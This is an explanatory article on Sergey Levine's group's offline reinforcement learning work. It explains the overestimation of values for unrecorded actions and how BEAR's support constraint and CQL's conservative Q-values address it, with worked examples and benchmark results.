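# Sergey Levine's conservative offline reinforcement learning: BEAR, CQL and the D4RL benchmark

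## Why learning from a fixed dataset leads to overestimated values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns how to act from rewards. The agent usually learns by trial and error, which means it acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and does not interact with the environment until training is over. Some papers call this batch, or fully off-policy, reinforcement learning.

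In 2019 and 2020, Sergey Levine's group at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues at Google published three papers on learning from fixed datasets. Two introduced methods, BEAR and CQL, and the third introduced a benchmark, D4RL. Levine is the senior author of all three. Aviral Kumar and Justin Fu, then doctoral students at Berkeley, led the work, and George Tucker of Google co-wrote each paper. Both methods start from the same fault in standard algorithms, which tend to assign high values to actions they have no information about when they train on a fixed dataset.

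### Why learn without trials

Live experience is expensive and, in some settings, dangerous. In the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Levine, Kumar and colleagues give medicine as one example. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained system treat patients, and trial and error would require them to use a partly trained one, which is out of the question. But existing treatment histories record what physicians did and what followed. In *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 post on Google's research blog, Tucker and Levine add autonomous driving and dialogue systems, and warn that collecting live data in such fields can be "costly, time consuming, or even irresponsible". In an interview for TWIML's *Stabilizing Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Levine said that nobody wants a learning agent to experiment on patients, "but maybe we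 can get some logs".

Levine's other reason is the size of existing datasets. Image recognition and language processing advanced by training on large datasets that researchers collected once and reused many times, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm collects new data each time it learns a new way of acting. According to the tutorial, a standard image-recognition challenge supplies 1.5 million training images, and a robot acting in equally varied surroundings should need a comparable amount of experience, which is impractical to collect again for every experiment. An offline algorithm could instead use everything a robot has ever recorded, including data from other tasks. In the tutorial's example, a cooking robot might learn to make a soup with onions and carrots from records of one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers.

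This hope depends on what the dataset contains. An agent that cannot explore may never discover a rewarding course of action if no part of it appears in the data. No algorithm can remove this problem, so Levine and colleagues assume that the data cover the rewarding parts of the task. Values are still overestimated when this assumption holds.

### Rewards, values and the Bellman update

At each step the agent is in a *state*, for example the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. It chooses an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and arrives in a next state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An offline dataset is a record of many such steps. The policy that produced them is called the *behaviour policy*. It is often unknown, and may be that of a person, a hand-written controller or an earlier learned policy.

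The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

A *Q-function* is a learned estimate of this discounted total for a given action in a given state. An agent with an accurate Q-function needs no further planning, because it can take the highest-valued action in each state. In modern systems the Q-function is a neural network, which outputs a value for any action, including actions absent from its training data.

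To train the network, the algorithm uses the fact that the value of an action equals the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. For a recorded step from state s, through action a, to reward r and next state s′, the *Bellman update* moves the estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions a′ the agent could take in s′. Only r comes from the data, and the rest of the target comes from the network's own current estimates, which is called *bootstrapping*.

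When actions are continuous, such as the forces of a robot's motors, an algorithm cannot feasibly check every a′ to find the maximum. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks together. The critic is the Q-function, and the actor is a policy that learns to choose the actions with the highest Q-values. The algorithm uses the actor's choice instead of searching for the maximum.

### Why the maximum favours overestimates

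Suppose that two actions are both truly worth 5, and that the network's estimate of each is independently off by one point, up or down with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two averages 5.5, because it is 6 in three cases out of four and 4 in the other. This overestimate grows with more actions or larger errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) attributes the bias to using the same estimates both to select an action and to evaluate it. Bootstrapping then spreads the bias. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how an inflated value in one state also inflates the values of the states that lead to it.

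Double Q-learning, the method in both titles, reduces this bias by using one set of estimates to select the action and another to evaluate it. This helps when the errors of the two sets are largely independent. But it cannot supply missing data, so two networks trained on the same records both lack data on any action that the records leave out.

In online learning, overestimation partly corrects itself. An agent that overrates an action will take it, observe a disappointing reward, and add that observation to its training data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, say such errors can even be useful online because they lead the agent to explore. In offline learning, the agent never takes the action during training, so it gets no observation that would correct the estimate, and each further update builds on the error.

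The trouble during training concerns actions more than states. Every state that enters the Bellman update comes from the dataset, as Levine and colleagues note, so the network works on states that it has seen. The action a′ in the target is different, because the algorithm chooses it for its high estimated value and nothing ties that choice to the records. It may be an *out-of-distribution action*, one that the dataset does not contain, or hardly contains, for the state in question. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, the paper that introduced BEAR, use the term *bootstrapping error* for the error that enters the Q-function in this way. In their analysis, the error in a value after an update is at most the new error made in that update plus the discounted error carried over from the next state. Training never directly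 reduces the error on out-of-distribution actions, so the supply of new error does not dry up. (Unfamiliar states do cause trouble later, once the finished policy starts to act and reaches situations that the behaviour policy rarely met.)

### A worked example

A simple example is an environment with a single state that always leads back to itself. Action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0, but only a appears in the dataset. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking a is worth 10. Suppose the network always rates b 2 points higher than a, whatever value it learns for a. The dataset has no examples of b that would correct this.

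Let the estimate for a begin at its true value of 10. The network then rates b at 12, the maximum selects b, and the update for a gives 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. That raises b to 13.8, and the next update gives 13.42 for a. The estimates climb until the update no longer changes them, which happens when

Q(a) = 1 + 0.9(Q(a) + 2)

The solution is Q(a) = 28, with b at 30. The trained agent always takes b, expects 30 and receives 0.

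Every record of a in this dataset is accurate, and a million more would leave the estimate at 28. If the network had rated b 2 points below a, the maximum would have selected a and the estimate would have stayed at the correct 10, so only an upward error in the value of b affects the result. The size of the effect depends on the discount factor. Each point by which the network overrates b relative to a adds 9 points to the estimated value of a in this example, and would add 99 with a discount factor of 0.99.

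With a fixed gap of 2 points, the estimates settle. If the network instead rated b 20 per cent above a, each update would multiply the old estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 before adding the reward, and the values would grow without limit. Kumar (2019), in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, describes training runs in which Q-values diverge and others in which they settle at wrong levels.

An online agent in the same environment would correct the overestimate. When it took b, it would receive a reward of 0, and the target for b would become 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27, below the current estimate of 30. Repeated trials would lower the estimate for b to 9, the true value of taking b once and a from then on. The estimate for a would return to 10, and the agent would choose a.

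### Evidence from trained agents

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether the lack of correction matters by training two agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both used the same actor-critic algorithm and learned from the same stream of one million steps, but only one chose the actions that produced the stream. The passive agent did far worse in every trial. Poor data cannot explain the difference, since the active agent learned well from the same data. They also gave an agent one million steps from a trained expert. The agent soon learned to take actions that the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

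Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained SAC, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agent's actual returns were negative, while its Q-values were large and positive. Kumar and Singh (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning*, put the estimates at around 10 billion in some cases. Levine's lecture slides, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, label the curves for returns and Q-values "how well it does" and "how well it thinks it does". Increasing the number of recorded steps tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000, did not fix the problem. This suggests that the cause is not overfitting, in which a model memorises a small dataset and which should ease with more data, even though performance can similarly improve early in training and then collapse.

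Overestimation probably does not fully explain such failures. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeated the comparison of active and passive agents on 57 Atari video games and again found that the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. Yet strong and growing overestimates appeared in only about 12 of the games. A more widespread problem was that the two agents differed on the best action, on average in more than 75 per cent of states. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the actions that the active agent preferred and less similar for the alternatives, which appear less often in the data. Having few examples of some actions can therefore lead an agent to rank actions wrongly even when it does not greatly overestimate their values.

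Offline training can sometimes succeed without special safeguards. Levine's slides describe a robot that learned to grasp objects by Q-learning from 580,000 recorded attempts and then succeeded in 87 per cent of its grasps. A further 28,000 live attempts, less than 5 per cent more data, raised the figure to 96 per cent. Success depends heavily on how varied the recorded actions are. Levine and colleagues observe that if the behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random, no action would be out of distribution, and standard actor-critic algorithms can do very well. Expert data are harder to learn from in this respect, because an expert who always acts well leaves no record of what happens after worse actions.

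### Two remedies, and what they take for granted

BEAR addresses this overestimation by restricting the policy, and therefore the actions used in the target of the Bellman update, to actions that the dataset supports. CQL instead trains the Q-function to give low values to poorly supported actions, so that the maximum no longer selects them.

Either would fix the worked example. If b is forbidden, or if its value falls below that of a, the update uses a alone and settles at 10. Both are forms of *pessimism*, which means treating a lack of evidence about an action as a reason to avoid it. Pessimism can also make the agent miss a better action. If b actually gave a reward of 5 instead of 0, the same precautions would keep the agent on a, at a value of 10, when 50 was available. Levine and colleagues already suspected in 2020 that excessive pessimism was among the larger obstacles to better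 results.

Both remedies also assume that the recorded rewards are correct. In the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), they change which actions the maximum may select or how highly the Q-function rates them, but they leave r unchanged, so they don't correct a badly chosen reward. If action a received its recorded reward of 1 for something the designers did not want, a pessimistic algorithm would still arrive at a value of 10 and choose a.

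## BEAR: allowing only actions that the data support

BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) grew out of SAC's failure on expert HalfCheetah data, where its Q-values were huge but its returns were negative. Kumar's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets* (2023), reports that even increasing the data from 1,000 to 1,000,000 recorded steps did not fix the problem.

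Kumar and colleagues express the build-up of error, described earlier, as a formula. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the total error in a Q-value after update k, and δₖ(s, a) the new error made in that update. Then, averaging over the possible next states s′,

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions a′, so a single action with a badly estimated value can determine the limit, as action b did in the looping-state example. BEAR takes the maximum over a smaller set of actions.

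### What a restriction gains and costs

Let Π be the set of policies that the algorithm may use in its updates. The paper's first theorem limits how far the learned policy can eventually fall short of the best possible one, on average over starting states:

shortfall ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · C(Π) · δ + α(Π)/(1 − γ)

Here δ is the largest update error under any allowed policy, averaged over the states in the data. The *concentrability coefficient* C(Π) measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the data, by comparing how often they could visit each state with how often the dataset contains it. Its smallest value is 1, when only the behaviour policy is allowed, and it may be infinite if allowed policies can visit states outside the dataset. The *suboptimality constant* α(Π) measures how much value an update loses because the restriction forbids the best action.

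Enlarging Π raises the first term and lowers the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula multiplies C(Π) · δ by 9,900 and α(Π) by only 100, so over long horizons, errors on states and actions unlike those in the data weaken the guarantee far more than a somewhat restrictive policy set does.

BEAR's rule excludes any action that the behaviour policy takes with probability below a threshold ε. A second theorem shows that C(Π) then has a finite upper bound, which depends on f(ε), the frequency in the data of the rarest state that the allowed policies can reach. The bound is loose. With f(ε) = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it allows C(Π) to be about 89,000 times its value for the behaviour policy. The theorems therefore give a reason for the design but are little help in predicting how well a trained agent will perform.

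They also do not establish how large δ is for rare actions. Kumar and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible network should have a small error on every supported action, even rare ones. That is optimistic, because passive agents on Atari tended to misjudge the actions they had seen less often.

### Support instead of distribution

Suppose a behaviour policy picks uniformly at random among ten actions, one of which earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. An agent that must match this distribution also acts at random and earns 0.1 on average. If it only has to stay within the distribution's *support*, the set of actions with more than negligible probability, it can take the best action every time and earn 1.

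Many methods measure the distance between policies by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities they give to each action. In this example, the policy that always takes the best action has a KL divergence of ln 10, about 2.3, from the behaviour policy, while a random policy has a divergence of 0. A KL penalty therefore discourages the agent from moving from random actions to the best one.

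Weakening the penalty does not always help. Kumar's 2019 blog post describes a corridor where the behaviour policy takes the wrong action with probability 0.9 at every state between start and goal. A strong penalty makes the agent copy this mistake, while a weak one lets it use unsupported actions elsewhere in the corridor, and their overestimated values spread back to the start. A support constraint avoids both problems because the right action is rare but present in the data.

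Kumar and colleagues direct this criticism at BCQ, an earlier method by Fujimoto and colleagues. BCQ trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset. A second network adjusts each proposal by a limited amount, and BCQ picks the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ amounts to behavioural cloning when it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and the size of the allowed adjustment increase.

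Kumar and colleagues regard BCQ as an implicit distribution constraint, but it differs from BEAR's support constraint partly in degree. In the ten-action example, an accurate generative model that proposes ten actions has a 65 per cent chance of including the best one, and more proposals would raise that chance.

### How the algorithm works

BEAR builds on an ordinary actor-critic method and repeats two steps:

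1. **Update the Q-functions.** For each recorded step, the algorithm samples several candidate actions from the actor at the next state. An ensemble of Q-networks, four in the original implementation, rates each candidate. BEAR combines the lowest rating, with a weight of 0.75, and the highest, with a weight of 0.25. The best combined rating enters the Bellman target for all the networks.
2. **Update the actor.** The actor learns to choose actions that even the lowest of the Q-networks rates highly, subject to a limit on how far its actions may differ from those of the behaviour policy. Since the behaviour policy is usually unknown, BEAR first fits a model to the recorded actions and samples from that.

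The limit uses *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. It requires a kernel k, a function that equals 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For actions x from the actor and y from the behaviour model,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 · average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

Two identical sets have a discrepancy of 0. BEAR requires the discrepancy, averaged over states, to stay at or below 0.05. It enforces this by *dual gradient descent*, raising the weight of a penalty while the discrepancy exceeds the threshold and lowering it otherwise. Once trained, the agent samples several actions from the actor and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

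MMD only approximates a support constraint. In the earlier example of ten random actions, with a kernel that is 1 for identical actions and 0 for different ones, always taking the best action gives an exact MMD² of 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9, and always taking an action outside the dataset gives 1.1. MMD therefore penalises a policy that the support constraint permits almost as heavily as one that it forbids.

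Kumar and colleagues accept that exact MMD matches whole distributions, so they rely on estimating it from few samples. In their simulations with up to about ten samples, a normal distribution was slightly closer in MMD to a uniform distribution over the same range than to itself. An estimate from so few samples therefore captures little about a distribution's shape, but it can still detect actions far outside its range. In training, four samples worked somewhat better than ten. The simulations support this argument when the policy spreads evenly over the supported actions, but they do not test a policy that concentrates on a single action, as a good policy often must.

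### What the experiments found

Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The main tasks were HalfCheetah, Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. Each dataset held one million steps from a random, a partly trained ("medium") or a near-optimal policy. They compared BEAR with methods including BCQ, behavioural cloning and TD3, a standard actor-critic method with no safeguard for offline training, and averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds.

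On medium data, which the paper describes as closest to practical use, BEAR outperformed BCQ and TD3 by large margins. BCQ often did about as well as behavioural cloning, which suggests that it mostly imitated the data. On near-optimal data, BEAR matched the recorded policy while TD3 failed. On random data, BCQ did poorly and TD3 did well, slightly better than BEAR according to Kumar's post. TD3's success there fits the diagnosis, since a random policy leaves no action out of distribution. Of the three methods, only BEAR coped with all three kinds of data.

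To test the support argument, the researchers replaced MMD with KL divergence. On medium data from Hopper and Walker2d, the KL version did worse and its Q-values tended to diverge. Tuning its penalty by hand made it stable, but it still did worse than MMD. On HalfCheetah, however, it performed well, so even the original paper's evidence for MMD was mixed.

Kumar and colleagues also report that performance sometimes declined during long training runs, and they had no rule for when to stop. They warn that restricting actions can be too cautious on data from a mixture of policies, where limits on the states the agent visits might work better. They leave efficient support matching in high-dimensional action spaces as an open problem.

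### A simpler method does as well

Later in 2019, *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu, Tucker and Nachum, tested which parts of BEAR mattered. Tucker had also co-written the BEAR paper. Their framework, BRAC, rebuilds BEAR from interchangeable parts, so they could change one at a time. They used the same four robots and, for each robot, five one-million-step datasets collected by a partly trained policy with different amounts of added noise.

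At the recommended threshold of 0.05, the penalty weight kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the MMD constraint. So in practice BEAR applied a heavy penalty rather than enforcing the limit its theory describes. A fixed penalty weight worked slightly better, and two Q-networks did nearly as well as four.

The table gives the average return over the five datasets for each robot. The last two columns are simplified versions of BEAR that use two Q-networks and a fixed penalty on the actor. These versions differ only in how they measure distance.

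| Robot | Behavioural cloning | BCQ | BEAR | MMD penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 1,251 | 1,781 | 2,015 | 2,412 | 2,233 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,908 | 5,559 | 5,326 | 6,168 | 6,074 |
| Hopper | 559 | 1,603 | 1,476 | 1,902 | 2,040 |
| Walker2d | 1,205 | 1,959 | 2,536 | 2,857 | 2,860 |

BEAR clearly improves on behavioural cloning, but it beats BCQ on only two of the four robots. On Hopper it falls behind BCQ because it scored 0 on one dataset. Both simplified versions beat BEAR on all four robots, and neither MMD nor KL is consistently better. Wu and colleagues found no evidence that matching support works better than matching distributions.

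Part of the disagreement may come from tuning. Wu and colleagues searched over learning rates and penalty strengths for every method, and warn that settings chosen for MMD can make KL look worse than it is. They selected the best settings by running the policies in the environment, which someone with only offline data could not do. Their datasets also came only from partly trained policies, so the comparison does not test the claim that BEAR copes with random and near-optimal data.

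They suggest that the distinction hardly mattered here because the added noise made the robots visit more varied states but did little to vary their actions within each state. They expect the distinction to matter more in other settings.

### What became of support constraints

Levine's group returned to the question in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), using data designed to expose the difference between support and distribution constraints. In these data, behaviour varies greatly in some states and hardly at all in others. Almost all drivers stop at a red light, for instance, but they merge onto a motorway in many different ways, some of them bad. A distribution constraint of uniform strength is then either too strict for merging or too loose for the red light. They argue that such constraints do well on D4RL because its datasets lack this unevenness.

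The researchers built four uneven datasets for AntMaze, in which the simulated Ant must cross a maze. BEAR scored 0 on all four. CQL, which they class as an implicit distribution constraint, scored between 42 and 73. A modified CQL that approximates a support constraint beat the original on three of the four, with the largest gain, from 55 to 73, on a dataset with especially uneven noise. Singh and colleagues reused settings from the corresponding D4RL tasks, so better tuning might have helped BEAR. Still, the results favour the principle of a support constraint but cast doubt on how BEAR applies it.

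Research in 2025 and 2026 still restricts the policy to actions that the data support, but mostly uses different methods to do so. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models the support with a diffusion model, a generative model that can represent several distinct kinds of behaviour. In *ReFORM*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) drop the distance penalty. They train one network to turn random noise from a bounded region into actions like those in the dataset. A second network learns which noise leads to high-valued actions, but may choose only from the same region. Every action is therefore one that the first network could have produced, and there is no penalty weight to tune.

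The same group found that a support constraint alone is not enough. In *LASER*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) describe a navigation task in which an agent with this constraint got stuck against a wall because its Q-function still had false peaks among the permitted actions. Entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, solved the problem. In 34 of 40 settings of OGBench, a newer benchmark from Levine's group, LASER achieved the best average success rate or came within 5 per cent of it. The support constraint is also only approximate, since the imitation network can produce actions that the data do not support.

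## CQL: learning value estimates that err on the low side

BEAR limits which actions the policy may choose, but it leaves the Q-values of all other actions uncorrected. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained BEAR on expert data from Hopper and found that the highest Q-value among several random actions exceeded that of the recorded actions. The gap widened during training, and the agent's performance eventually declined.

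Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the Q-values of actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain. The policy then needs no separate constraint, and the algorithm needs no model of the behaviour policy. CQL adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm such as SAC.

### Building the objective

A Q-network learns by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from what they should be. In ordinary training the loss is the *Bellman error*, the squared difference between a Q-value and its target y, averaged over the recorded steps:

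½ · average (Q(s, a) − y)²

Only recorded actions enter this average, so nothing holds down the values of the others. CQL therefore adds a term that pushes values down. Let μ be some way of choosing actions in each state, such as the current policy. The loss becomes

α · (average Q of actions drawn from μ) + Bellman error

The number α sets the strength of the push. On recorded actions the Bellman error resists it, but the result is still too low everywhere. A third term corrects for this by pushing up the values of the recorded actions:

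α · (average Q of actions drawn from μ − average Q of recorded actions) + Bellman error

It remains to choose μ. The actions with the highest Q-values are the ones a policy will exploit, so CQL gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q). This choice maximises the average Q-value plus the entropy of μ, or how varied its choices are. Substituting it into the loss gives the version called CQL(H):

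α · average [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + Bellman error

The sum runs over all possible actions a′, and a is the recorded action. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. For two actions with Q-values of 5 and 6, it equals 6.31, and 73 per cent of the downward push falls on the higher-valued action. With continuous actions, the algorithm estimates the sum from ten random actions and ten from the policy. The CQL(ρ) variant starts from the previous policy instead of treating all actions alike, which makes training steadier when actions have many dimensions.

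### A two-action example

For a single state with fixed targets, calculus gives the exact result. Let β(a) be the share of recorded steps that contain action a. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to each Q(a) is zero:

α(μ(a) − β(a)) + β(a)(Q(a) − y(a)) = 0

Solving for Q(a) gives

Q(a) = y(a) − α(μ(a)/β(a) − 1)

CQL thus lowers the value of an action that is more likely under μ than in the data, and raises the value of one that is less likely. In the table, μ is the current policy, α is 1, and the target for action 2 is 2 points too high. The last column is the average of the two values, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

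| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Value of the policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability in the data | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Probability under the policy | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| True value | 5 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Target | 5 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Push-down term only | 4.75 | 2 | 2.55 |
| Both terms | 5.75 | 3 | 3.55 |

With both terms, the policy's estimated value drops from 5.8 to 3.55, which is below the true 4.2. Action 1 is now overrated, at 5.75 instead of 5, but the next policy update will correctly favour it. Without the push-up term, no action is overrated, but the estimate falls much further than necessary.

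In this example, any α above 0.27 ranks the actions correctly, but the policy's estimated value is a lower bound only if α is at least 0.71.

### What the theorems guarantee

The average penalty on the policy's value in a state is α · D, where

D = Σ (π(a) − β(a))² / β(a)

and π is the policy. D is 0 when the policy matches the data and positive otherwise. In the example it is 2.25, the difference between 5.8 and 3.55. Kumar and colleagues build three main guarantees on this fact.

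- **A lower bound (Theorem 3.2).** If μ equals the policy and α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, then with high probability the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value in any recorded state. The bound applies to the policy's average and does not cover every single action. The α it requires shrinks as the dataset grows. A companion theorem extends the bound to a policy that changes slowly during training, which is why CQL's actor learns at about a tenth of the Q-network's usual rate.
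- **A wider gap (Theorem 3.4).** For large enough α, each update makes recorded actions look better relative to those of μ than they truly are. In the example, the behaviour policy is truly worth 0.6 more than the learned policy. The raw targets put it 0.6 below, and CQL puts it 1.65 above.
- **Safe improvement (Theorem 3.6).** With high probability, the learned policy's true return falls short of the behaviour policy's by at most a margin ζ. More data reduce ζ, and a longer horizon increases it. The theorem protects against a large decline but does not promise a policy close to the best.

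The proofs treat each Q-value as a separate entry in a table and assume that the data contain every action in every recorded state. The second assumption excludes actions missing from the data, which are the ones that cause the trouble. If β(a) is 0, the formula divides by zero and the loss pushes Q(a) down without limit. In practice, a network's values for different actions are linked, so CQL depends on how the network generalises. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear models and a simplified model of neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves a guarantee for one form of CQL with more general models, assuming that the model can represent both the optimal Q-function and the result of any Bellman update.

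Reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, also raised doubts about the theory. All four reviewers on NeurIPS's page for *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) praised the idea or the experiments. But one pointed out that a lower bound alone proves little, since an estimate of 0 satisfies it whenever rewards are positive. The authors then added a policy improvement result. Another reviewer recommended rejection, then raised the score from 3 to 6 after the authors replied. According to the meta-review, NeurIPS accepted the paper on condition that the authors change it significantly.

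That reviewer also objected that the theorem requires an α that depends on the policy, which changes as CQL trains. This objection went unanswered. The problem appears in the two-action example when the targets stay fixed while both μ and the policy follow the Q-values, as in CQL(H). With α = 1, the values settle at about 5.27 and 4.93. The ranking is correct, but the policy's estimated value, 5.13, exceeds its true value, 4.59. A larger α doesn't restore the lower bound here, because it also moves the policy closer to the data, which shrinks D. The correct ranking is therefore a more reliable benefit of CQL than the lower bound.

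The safe-improvement theorem also shows that CQL resembles older methods. CQL in effect maximises the return estimated from the data minus a penalty proportional to D. In the earlier example of ten equally common actions, D is 9 for a policy that always takes the best one and 0 for a policy that acts at random. A support constraint would treat both policies alike. This is why Levine's group later classed CQL as an implicit distribution constraint.

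### Predicted and actual values

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the lower bound holds for neural networks by comparing each method's predicted value with the return its policy earned. They used three Hopper datasets, two of which combine data from several policies. The table shows predicted minus actual value, so negative numbers are underestimates. The ensemble takes the lowest prediction of 20 Q-networks, a common precaution against overestimation.

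| Dataset | CQL | Push-down term only | Ensemble of 20 | BEAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

CQL underestimated in all three cases, but by much less than the version without the push-up term. BEAR's estimates were the closest on the medium data but too high in all three cases. CQL's estimates were also not trivially low, at least for this one robot. The push-up term improved performance on the medium data, where removing it cut the average return from 1,866 to 1,028, but removing it made almost no difference on medium-expert.

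Good estimates depend on a suitable α. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim as a critic that is conservative enough "without becoming uselessly pessimistic". For the simulated robots, Kumar and colleagues let the algorithm adjust α to keep the gap between the log-sum-exp and the recorded actions' values near a chosen threshold. A threshold of 2 sometimes drove α into the millions and Q-values down to around −1 million. On data from human demonstrations, a threshold of 5 worked, while 10 often let Q-values rise above a million. The researchers could choose between these settings by looking at the predicted values, without running the policy.

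### Mazes, robot hands and Atari

CQL made its clearest gains in AntMaze, where no recorded trajectory solves the harder mazes, so the agent has to combine parts of several trajectories, which researchers call *stitching*. On the medium-sized maze with "play" data, CQL succeeded in 61.2 per cent of attempts, while behavioural cloning, SAC, BEAR and two versions of BRAC all scored 0. On the two large-maze datasets, CQL reached 15.8 and 14.9 per cent, and the other methods again scored 0. In the simplest maze, BEAR scored 73 per cent and CQL 74. Much of the gain came from adjusting α automatically. With α fixed at 5, CQL succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts on one of the large-maze datasets.

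The results on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, were more modest. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Trained on human demonstrations of twirling a pen, CQL(H) scored 37.5 and CQL(ρ) 55.8, against 34.4 for behavioural cloning. On a larger pen dataset, which adds data from a cloned policy, cloning scored 56.9 and the better CQL variant 40.3, although Kumar and colleagues say that only CQL improves on cloning in Adroit. No method reached 10 on the other three tasks, so even those that scored several times higher than others failed almost completely.

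The Atari tests used 1 per cent of the experience that an online agent had collected while learning each game. CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, compared with 384 for the best earlier method, and 61 on Breakout, compared with 11. Its advantage was smaller on Seaquest, at 779 to 673. With 10 per cent of the data, earlier methods overtook CQL on two of the five games. This fits the theory, since pessimism should help most when data are scarce. All the robot results are averages over four training runs, and one NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper did not report their spread.

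### Larger datasets and a real robot

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022), from Levine's group and Google, tested CQL on a much larger scale by training a single agent on 40 Atari games. The data were 400 million steps recorded early in the training of other agents. The recorded play averaged 51 per cent of human performance, and the CQL agent reached 77.8 per cent. Decision transformers, which learn by imitating recorded actions that led to a specified return, reached 30.6 per cent. On better data, which included expert play, CQL scored 114.1 per cent and decision transformers 111.8 per cent. Q-learning therefore helped most when there was little good behaviour to copy. Because of the cost, the main experiments used only one training run.

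Earlier work had found that standard CQL did not perform better with larger networks, so the researchers switched to a deeper image-recognition network, predicted a distribution of returns instead of a single average, and normalised the network's internal features. They set α to 0.05, far below the 0.5 to 4 used in the original Atari experiments. *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of offline reinforcement learning, ranks CQL among the best-performing methods but notes that feature normalisation may be able to replace some of the usual restraints on Q-values.

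Kumar and Singh describe a test in which a real robot had to open a drawer and take out an object. The researchers combined recordings of the final task with older recordings of other behaviour, which they assigned a reward of 0. No trajectory showed the whole sequence. CQL could still carry value back from the rewarded ending to the earlier steps, and the robot succeeded in 7 of 8 trials, while the strongest method based on behavioural cloning failed in all of them.

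### Too much pessimism

The main objection to CQL is that it also penalises good actions. If action 2 in the example were truly worth 6, its target would be correct, but CQL would still lower it to 3 and rank it second.

Every pessimistic method runs this risk, but *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses methods whose penalty depends on uncertainty and so shrinks as data accumulates. CQL's penalty depends on the ratio μ(a)/β(a), so for a given α, an action that makes up 5 per cent of the data gets the same penalty whether the dataset has twenty steps or a million. Kumar and colleagues show how to make the penalty depend on the number of examples, but their main algorithm does not.

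Kumar and Singh argue that CQL is less cautious than methods that constrain the policy, because it need not restrict unfamiliar actions whose values are already low. The AntMaze results support this advantage. But it does not help with a rare action whose high estimated value is correct, because the push-down term acts most strongly on high estimates. Pessimism can also limit transfer to new tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few is More*, use CQL to train teams of agents in StarCraft II and say that more conservatism on the training tasks usually leads to worse performance on unfamiliar ones.

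*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) presents a method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions altogether. The method replaces the maximum in the Bellman target with V(s′), an estimate of what the better recorded actions in the next state are worth. It trains V with a squared error that gives weight τ to Q-values above V and 1 − τ to those below. If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 10, then V is 5 for τ = 0.5 and 9 for τ = 0.9, and it approaches 10 as τ approaches 1. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with Q-values above V.

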